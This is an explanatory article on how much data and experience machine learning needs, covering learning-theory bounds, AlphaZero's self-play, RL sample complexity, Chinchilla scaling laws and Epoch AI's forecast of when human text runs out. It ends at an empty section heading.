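# How much data and real-world experience machine learning needs, and whether gathering it limits AI progress

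## What data, experience and a bottleneck are

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from data, whereas older methods relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. The data may be things people have already produced, such as text or photographs, or it may come from the program's own attempts at a task. Either way, current systems need a lot of it. Developers train leading language models on trillions of words, and a chess program that DeepMind built in 2017 played tens of millions of games against itself before it reached full strength. Whether this need for data will hold back AI progress is disputed, partly because people use the word "data" for several different things.

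### Learning from examples

Most current systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, which depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

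A language model processes text as tokens. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a token as roughly a short word or word fragment. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

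DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had about 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to the interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla's training took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

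### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training program makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. This does not require a record of right answers. One complete attempt, such as a game of chess or a try at a mathematics problem, is called an episode or rollout.

For a language model, a developer typically takes a problem whose answer a program can check, has the model write many solutions, and adjusts its parameters to make the solutions that pass more likely. Patel puts the number of these attempts, called rollouts, at hundreds to thousands per task. He describes this as a way of making synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces), in which the developer uses compute to find good answers and then trains the model on them.

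This only works if some attempts succeed. When every rollout on a problem earns zero reward, the results don't show how to change the parameters. *CoScale-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends removing such problems from the training set. The learner therefore needs a useful prior, which is whatever it knows or assumes before it sees the data for a task. Pretraining supplies one, which is a large part of why developers usually put RL second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RL) and from extra compute at the time of use.

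Attempting a mathematics problem takes little besides compute. Other attempts require a person or machine to act in the world and wait for the result, and the data they produce is real-world experience. A simulator, a program that imitates the world and returns the consequences of each action, can sometimes supply the data instead.

### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach that level. A method can improve one by giving up some of the other.

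Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange for a family of RL methods that store past experience and can train on it repeatedly. They varied the updates-to-data ratio, the number of times the training program adjusts the parameters for each new step of experience. In an invented example, a simulated robot might need one million steps of experience to learn to walk at one adjustment per step, but only 500,000 at four adjustments per step. It would then need half as much data but twice as many adjustments, two million instead of one million.

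Across several sets of simulated control tasks, the data requirement followed a simple curve:

D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

Here σ is the updates-to-data ratio, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. As σ rises, the second term shrinks and D falls towards D_min, the minimum data needed however many updates the algorithm makes. D_min is an estimate for particular algorithms and tasks, so a better algorithm might lower it. Raising the ratio carelessly can make performance worse, and Rybkin and colleagues had to retune other training settings each time they changed it. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that a larger network, like a higher ratio, uses more compute but reduces the data needed, and that for each level of data efficiency, one combination of the two needed the least compute.

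Whether a developer should save data or compute depends on their relative cost. Rybkin and colleagues write the total budget as C + δD, where C is compute, D is data and δ is the cost of one unit of data expressed in compute. For a board game that runs on a chip, δ is tiny, so wasting games matters little. For a robot arm with a human supervisor, δ is large, so it makes sense to use a lot of computation to learn more from each attempt.

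### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A statement such as "AI needs too much data" may refer to any of four quantities:

- distinct real data, which people or the world produced and which counts only once however often a model reads it;
- total data processed, which includes repeats and synthetic data;
- compute;
- elapsed time, from the start of training to the end.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses separate terms for the amount of distinct data and the amount processed. D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of derived tokens, which come from rereading or paraphrasing the fresh ones. The model processes D + D′ tokens, and the compute required grows with that sum. But the model learns as much as it would from D + ηD′ fresh tokens, where η lies between 0 (a derived token adds nothing) and 1 (it is as good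 as a fresh one).

Suppose a model with 600 million parameters is trained on a collection of 30 billion tokens, passing through it four times. The distinct data is 30 billion tokens, the total processed is 120 billion, and the compute is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Elapsed time depends on the hardware. If the work divides evenly, ten times as many chips could finish in about a tenth of the time without changing the other three numbers.

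### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the chess program mentioned at the outset, shows how much these quantities can differ. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started from a network with random parameters. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move in training, the program simulated 800 continuations from the current position, using the network's estimates to focus on promising lines. It played both sides. At the end of the game the rules gave a score of −1, 0 or +1, and the training program adjusted the parameters to bring the estimates closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the moves that the simulations had favoured. The program then used the updated network to play the next games.

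| Quantity | AlphaZero learning chess |
|---|---|
| Distinct real data | No human games, only the rules |
| Total data processed | 44 million self-play games; 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion positions |
| Compute | 5,000 chips generating games for 9 hours, about 45,000 chip-hours, plus a few dozen chips for adjusting the network |
| Elapsed time | About 9 hours, with play stronger than the champion program Stockfish after 4 |

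The count of games comes from the 2017 preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), gives the same nine hours and 5,000 chips (first-generation TPUs, which Google designs for neural networks), but lists 16 chips for adjusting the network instead of the preprint's 64. This difference hardly affects the total. In the 2018 evaluation, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6.

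A person playing one-hour games without stopping would need about 5,000 years to play the 44 million chess games that AlphaZero played in training. By that standard AlphaZero was a very inefficient learner, but this made no practical difference because the games required only compute and thousands of chips could play them at the same time. On a single chip, the same self-play would have taken about five years. Training time also doesn't depend only on the number of games. In the preprint, the board game Go took fewer than half as many games as chess (21 million) but nearly four times as long (34 hours), because the program spent 200 milliseconds on each move instead of 40. The 2018 paper reports a longer Go run of 13 days.

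All this speed depended on the rules. Silver and colleagues gave the program "perfect knowledge of the game rules", and the rules of chess amount to a perfect simulator. They give the exact next position after any move, as fast as a chip can calculate it, and determine who has won without a human judge. A robot learning to fold clothes has none of these advantages. Nobody can write down exact rules for how a crumpled shirt will move, and judging whether the result counts as folded is hard. A faster chip also doesn't shorten a real attempt, which takes as long as the cloth and motors take to move.

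AlphaZero also shows the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. The team trained a separate network for each game. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, though the same learning algorithm can master both. A trained system's failure on unfamiliar tasks is therefore weak evidence about how quickly its algorithm could learn them from new data.

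### Testing for a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage holds progress back most, so that more of the others adds little. A simple test is whether progress would speed up if that input alone increased. An input can be scarce without being a bottleneck. For example, AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, but it did not need any.

Qin and colleagues apply a version of this test to pretraining. They call a run compute-bound if further training on repeated or paraphrased text still lowers the loss. It is data-bound if such training no longer helps but fresh text would. If fresh text would not help either, the run is model-bound, and the developer needs a larger network. The compute-bound range narrowed as models grew and as fresh text became more plentiful relative to model size, so the same input can pass the test at one scale and fail it at another. Their largest models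 had 600 million parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, so the exact boundaries for frontier models are extrapolated.

The test can also mislead. Qin and colleagues found combinations of compute and data at which increasing either alone left the loss roughly unchanged, while increasing both lowered it. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

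Elapsed time needs slightly different treatment because nobody can buy more of it. The test is whether the result would arrive sooner if everything else doubled. Testing whether a shirt survives fifty washes takes as long as fifty washes, however many washing machines are available. Extra machines would let the experimenter test more shirts, which may or may not be what the experimenter needs.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

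Data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage, a breakdown that Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley. Quantity is the problem when a developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. Quality is the problem when the data demonstrates the right skill poorly; one remedy would be expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Coverage is the problem when a skill or situation is missing from the data altogether. Davidson's example is a collection that includes finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. Another million finished spreadsheets would do very little to fill that gap.

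Patel argues that AI systems have improved mainly because developers widened and improved their data, and that it is unclear whether sample efficiency in training has risen much. He points to data companies that hire specialists for tasks as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. He is inferring this from the outside, since the laboratories do not publish a breakdown of where their gains come from. Davidson is more optimistic about what AI could achieve with limited data, but also thinks it plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of what researchers usually measure as algorithmic progress. If so, past gains are a poor guide to how well future systems will perform where good data does not yet exist.

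How little data could a learner need in principle, and how far are current systems from that limit? Is the supply of human text running out, and how much can repetition and synthetic data add to it? How many attempts does learning by trial and error take, and do people really learn from fewer? How much of the experience that robots and vehicles need can a simulator provide? Can systems already in use learn from the work they do? When does waiting for real-world results, rather than the supply of chips, determine how fast AI improves? Would that wait slow an intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that some researchers expect once AI systems do AI research themselves?

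## How little data could suffice in principle

The number of examples a learner needs depends largely on how many possible answers it has to choose between. Learning theory, the part of computer science that studies this question, gives the exact relationship for simple cases.

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) treated learning as acquiring a program for a task without anyone explicitly writing it. He required that the learner probably succeed, that the program make few errors, and that finding it take a feasible amount of computing time. He allowed for occasional failure because a random sample can be unlucky, and for some errors because even a typical sample misses some rare cases. Textbooks call the first two requirements "probably approximately correct" learning.

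### A bound for a finite list of rules

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the mathematics with a newcomer to an island who wants to predict which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. The newcomer has a list of candidate rules, such as "tasty if the colour is between these two shades and the softness between these two values", tastes some papayas, and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. If one of the rules on the list is correct, this number of papayas is enough:

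m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of examples, H is the list of candidate rules (the hypothesis class), |H| is the number of rules in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the error rate the newcomer will tolerate on new papayas, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a rule whose error rate is above ε.

The proof starts with a bad rule, one that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of papayas. The chance that it gets one random papaya right is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets all m tasted papayas right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

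With 2²⁰ candidate rules (about a million), 1% error and 95% confidence, ln|H| is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so about 1,700 examples are enough. With 2¹⁰ rules (about a thousand), about 1,000 are enough. Making the list a thousand times shorter therefore reduces the requirement by only about 700 examples. The error rate matters much more, since reducing it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the requirement by ten.

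These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer on a particular problem. They also depend on conditions that often fail. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule on the list is perfect. The newcomer can no longer discard a rule after one mistake and has to compare error rates, which takes many more examples. For this case Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a bound of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². With a million rules and the same tolerances, about 350,000 examples are enough to get within one percentage point of the best rule on the list. The examples must also come from the same source as the cases on which the newcomer will use the rule, because papayas from another island might follow a different rule.

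The formula also leaves out computing time. Valiant pointed out that a secure cipher is easy to compute but infeasible to learn, even for someone who can see the encryption of any message they choose. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. About 9,200 examples are enough, according to the formula, to learn to predict one bit of its output with 1% error, but no computer could try all the keys to find one that fits those examples.

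### Why large networks learn anyway

A computer stores each parameter of a neural network with limited precision, so the number of possible networks is finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that d parameters of 64 bits each allow at most 2^(64d) different rules. For a network with one million parameters, small by current standards, the first formula gives about 4.4 billion examples for 1% error, or more than 4,000 per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Predicting tokens is a different task from sorting papayas, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the formula clearly does not describe how networks learn in practice.

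The count is correct as a worst case, in which the learner may pick any rule that fits the data, including a useless one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that gives the recorded answer for every papaya in the sample and "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but in their example it misclassifies half of all new papayas. A large enough network could represent a rule like this, but training usually finds a better one.

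A small change to the proof allows for such preferences. The original version treats all rules alike, so each gets an equal share of the permitted chance of failure, δ. Suppose instead that each rule h gets a share p(h), fixed before any data arrives, and that the shares add up to at most 1. By the same steps, a rule that fits all the data is good enough once

m ≥ (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of rules. A rule with a share of 2⁻²⁰ needs about 1,700 examples even if the list is infinitely long. If training strongly favours some rules from the start, a network with billions of parameters could learn those rules from relatively little data.

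There are good reasons to expect such a preference. Many settings of the parameters produce almost the same behaviour, and training moves in small steps from a random start, which makes some rules much easier to reach than others. Researchers have not settled how much of large networks' success each of these explains.

### No efficient learning without a prior

The shares p(h) are a prior. Every learning algorithm needs one because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove for yes-or-no classification. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe each object, which makes 2²⁰ possible objects, and that the training set has fewer than half that many examples. Then for any algorithm there is some task on which, with probability at least 1/7, its error rate is at least 1/8, even though another algorithm would find a perfect rule for that task.

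A learner can't infer anything about other objects from an example unless it assumes some connection between them. For every labelling that fits the data and marks a particular unseen object "yes", another fits and marks it "no". Averaged over all labellings, any learner mislabels half of the unseen objects. So without such an assumption, half a million examples can fail to achieve what 1,700 achieve when the learner knows that the answer is one of a million rules.

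Some algorithms can still perform better than others on real tasks. Nearly all of those labellings have no pattern, but the tasks people care about usually have one, so a prior that favours patterns helps a great deal. A developer supplies part of the prior by choosing the network's design, and pretraining supplies more. People get theirs from evolution and earlier experience.

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior broad enough to cover any pattern a computer could generate. The learner gives every program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs that conflict with the observations, then predicts the next observation by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

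Suppose a program K bits long generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. Whenever the vote is wrong, the programs that predicted wrongly held at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards them. With a suitable encoding of programs, the total weight starts at no more than 1, so after M mistakes it is at most 2⁻ᴹ. The true program is never wrong and keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so M cannot be greater than K. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. For processes that involve chance, a similar theorem limits the total expected squared error of the predicted probabilities to a constant multiple of K.

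No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to tell which of them will run forever without producing the next digit. The value of K also depends somewhat on the programming language, and nobody can calculate it for English text or for driving a car. The theorem therefore doesn't show how far current systems are from the limit. It also doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because when a sequence has no pattern, the shortest program for it is about as long as the sequence itself, and a guarantee of no more mistakes than that is useless.

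### Choosing which questions to ask

Valiant also considered learners that could choose a case and ask an "oracle", such as a human expert, whether it fits the concept, rather than relying only on the examples they were given. This can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a plastic softens, somewhere between 0 and 100 °C. Each test shows only whether a sample softened at one temperature. If the engineer tests random temperatures and uses the highest one at which the plastic stayed hard as the estimate, the average error falls to one degree after about 100 tests. It takes about 300 tests to be 95% sure that the error is below one degree.

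If the engineer chooses the temperatures, the first test is at 50 °C and the second at 25 or 75, depending on the result. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests narrow it to 0.8 degrees. Narrowing it to a tenth of a degree takes about 1,000 random tests or 10 chosen ones. In general, the number of random tests needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of chosen tests grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. But the engineer must run the chosen tests one after another, whereas with enough ovens she could run all the random ones at once.

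This works because every answer rules out half of the possibilities. No series of yes-or-no questions can do better on average, so telling a million rules apart takes at least about 20 answers. In many problems, no available question rules out that many possibilities. If a lock has 20 switches and opens at only one setting, each failed attempt rules out just one of about a million settings, and finding the right one takes about half a million attempts on average. Valiant noticed the same difficulty and concluded that his learner also needed some examples that fit the concept. For the lock, one example of the right setting would be enough.

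### The cost of learning by acting

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine what data it gets. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied problems with |S| possible situations, called states, and |A| possible actions, both finite. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a random next state, with probabilities the learner doesn't know. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a discount factor less than 1.

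The largest possible total reward is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This number is also the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps.

The algorithm that Azar and colleagues analysed tries every action in every state the same number of times, estimates the probabilities from the results, and then calculates the best plan as if those estimates were exact. To find the best achievable total reward from each starting point to within ε, it needs a number of samples that grows as

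|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Azar and colleagues also gave a proof that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems of a given size, which makes this the minimax rate.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the proof of this lower limit that the same three researchers published in a 2013 article. The rate itself still holds, because Zurek and Chen give a new proof for learners that decide in advance how often to try each action and, for learners that adapt as they go, cite a 2020 result with the same dependence on everything except the logarithmic factor.

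The cube makes long horizons look extremely expensive, because a horizon ten times as long multiplies the requirement by 1,000. But this compares errors of the same absolute size, while the total reward at stake has also grown tenfold. If the tolerated error is instead a fixed fraction κ of the largest possible total, then ε = κ/(1 − γ), and the formula becomes

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)κ²)

The number of samples required now grows only in proportion to the horizon. The upper bound from Azar and colleagues covers only ε below 1, but Zurek and Chen extended the guarantee to every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), which includes these larger errors. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a tolerance of 5%, the formula gives 400 million samples for a horizon of 100 steps and 4 billion for a horizon of 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

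Rare events help explain this growth. Suppose a robot drops what it is carrying about once every 100 steps. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 drops, or 10,000 steps. If it drops things once every 1,000 steps, the same relative accuracy takes 100,000 steps. Longer plans depend on rarer events, so the learner needs more steps to see enough of them.

The rate overstates how much data a learner needs when states resemble one another, because it covers problems in which learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, but AlphaZero became stronger than the champion program after training on about 2.9 billion. Its network could apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. The rate also understates how much real-world experience is needed, because it assumes the learner can try any action in any state at will.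 A simulator can often start from any state, but a robot has to reach a state before it can try an action there.

### What a falling apple could reveal

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *That Alien Message* that the limits on how much can be learned from little data are far beyond anything people are used to. In his story, the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about seven weeks people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. They spend ten years analysing it before the next grid arrives. From the first grid they form the theory that it is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second shows that the objects move, and the third gives them enough information about acceleration to correct their physics. The fourth adds little, and later grids look almost exactly as predicted. To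 check that they aren't fitting noise, they show brilliant students only the first 32 rows of a grid and test the students' models on the other 224.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, since each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But he argues that this limit, set by Solomonoff induction, is far above what the people in his story achieve.

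By a simple count of bits, this is not absurd. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7 million bits, and the equations of physics are short. But most of those bits describe the colour of the apple and the shape of the background.

titotal (2023), in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?*, agrees that a few frames would reveal a lot. Two frames of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions, and a third would show that motion can speed up. After that, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, expects each frame to add less and less. The frames show an apple accelerating downwards but not why. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could push or pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass outside the picture,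 which a learner that prefers simple theories has reason to doubt.

Two apples in the same picture would not help much. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity does. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy lead balls in the 1790s with a special balance shielded from air currents. Distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's takes even finer measurements, such as those of the slight bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse.

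The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that a superintelligence would find it fairly likely, and acknowledges that Yudkowsky's passage can be read in other ways. The weaker claim is plausible, but it depends little on the apple footage, because a learner with enough computing power could write down Einstein's equations without seeing any frames, just as Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it.

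What matters is whether the frames would make the theory more credible. For two theories A and B and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

The left side is the odds between the theories after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second compares how well each theory predicted the data. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels for a falling apple, so the second ratio is 1. If the learner began by thinking Newton's theory 1,000 times as likely, it will still think so after a million frames, however intelligent it is.

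Yudkowsky could reply that a real photograph contains more than the apple's motion, and that any detail even slightly connected to the laws of physics counts as evidence. That is true in principle, and nobody can list everything a perfect reasoner might notice. titotal considers whether the colours in the image might reveal something about light, but objects that the spectrum depends on temperature and other things the learner doesn't know. In addition, titotal's own pictures are computer-generated, by software with neither theory of gravity in it. A learner could not easily rule this out for any picture, so it would have to treat "someone drew this" as another explanation that fits.

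A learner can thus fall short either because it uses its data badly or because the data does not contain the answer. Better algorithms or more compute can help with the first problem, and the people in Yudkowsky's story illustrate how much they might help. The second problem requires different data. If the engineer testing plastic has an oven that reaches only 60 °C and the plastic softens at 80 °C, a thousand more tests will show only that it softens somewhere above 60 °C. A good prior based on earlier knowledge of plastics might suggest 80 °C, but the engineer would need a hotter oven to check.

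## Scaling laws and the supply of human text

Learning theory gives exact limits for idealised learners but no figure for English text, so researchers measure the data needs of language models by experiment. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record how well each predicts text, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

Researchers score each model by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). No model can reach zero, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way.

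### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The loss L depended on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D roughly as follows:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which reflects how unpredictable the text is. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. No model went through its whole text collection even once, so every token in D was new to the model.

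The researchers estimated the best balance of N and D in three ways, one of which was fitting this formula. Their fitted constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20. To investigate the discrepancy, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a published graph and refitted the formula.

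| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new constants are still uncertain, especially B, which has a standard error of 1,293.

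For Chinchilla, the refitted law gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Most of this is E, which no amount of training can remove. The data term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens, or about 6.7 times as many with the refitted β.

### Why parameters and data grow together

Training compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the number of tokens. A very large model trained on little text has a large data term, and a small model trained on a lot of text has a large parameter term. The loss is lowest where moving compute from one to the other no longer helps:

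αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Because α and β are nearly equal, N and D have to grow at nearly the same rate to keep the two sides equal. Each therefore grows roughly with the square root of compute. A hundred times as much compute requires about ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

This differed from the advice Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave in 2020, which was to use a tenfold increase in compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training, which the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run. OpenAI followed the older pattern with GPT-3, training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

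DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. By the refitted law, the two models' losses differ by only about 0.026, so a small change in loss can accompany a substantial change in ability.

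The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts could be interpreted in ways that differed by up to 15.2%, but every interpretation gave a ratio of about 20. The ratio does depend on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

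That ratio is also best only for training. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer a smaller one trained on more text, because each answer then takes less compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained. In 2024, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. Overtraining uses up the supply of text faster.

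### What an unlimited model would save

Larger models can also reach a given loss with less text. The law gives an upper limit on this saving. At the optimum, the parameter term is β/α times the data term, so the two together equal (1 + β/α)B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no parameter term. It reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens D′ for which

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)B/D^β

and therefore

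D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, an unlimited model needs about 8.5 times less text than a compute-optimal one. With the refitted constants it needs about 7.1 times less. Most of the saving comes early, and the compute bill rises quickly, as these calculations from the refitted law show:

| Parameters | Tokens needed to match Chinchilla's loss | Compute relative to Chinchilla |
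|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| 700 billion | about 390 billion | about 3 |
| 7 trillion | about 250 billion | about 18 |
| Unlimited | about 190 billion | Unlimited |

These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 16 billion parameters. They also assume a single pass through the text and a standard training recipe. A different recipe could lower the data term, and the law gives no minimum for untried recipes.

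The formula may be wrong for very large models with little data. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that a shortage of text raises a large model's loss as much as a small one's. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and found that having less text raised the loss more for larger models. If the same holds at larger scales, a model of unlimited size would save less text than the formula suggests. *Skaling* (2026) also links the two terms, and on one collection of training runs its formula predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla law's error.

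Even if the optimistic figure is right, making networks larger while training them in the same way would not bring them close to human sample efficiency, because people learn a language from far fewer than 190 billion words.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion. The best-known estimate of whether people have written that much usable text comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 revision with the same title, they moved their central estimate to 2028.

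The revised forecast starts by estimating how much text is on the web. The researchers searched Google for words whose frequency they knew, and used the number of results to estimate that Google's index held about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

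Much of this text is repetitive or badly written. They judged from filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much loss of performance. They then raised the estimate because a model can usefully read the same text several times, arriving at about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This total includes repeated readings, so the amount of distinct text is smaller.

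The demand estimate averaged two projections. One continued the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other projected compute and applied the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a training set of D = √(20C/6) tokens for a compute budget of C FLOP. In the combined projection, a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining brought the date forward to 2027 at five times the compute-optimal ratio and to 2025 at a hundred times.

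The two estimates of the stock differ mainly because the team changed its judgement about quality. In 2022 it counted roughly equal amounts of web text and curated sources such as books and papers, about 10 trillion tokens in total. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, so the team raised its estimate about fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text added another factor of two to five. The estimate changed by a factor of 30 in two years, so forecasts based on it are rough at best.

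Epoch AI also did not expect progress to stop on the exhaustion date. Developers could keep making models larger while the text stayed fixed, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. The 7- to 8.5-fold saving in text derived above gives a similar answer. An infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of text matches a compute-optimal model trained on 7 to 8.5 times as much, and training the latter would take about 50 times the compute of a compute-optimal model trained on the original amount.

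### The supply in late 2026

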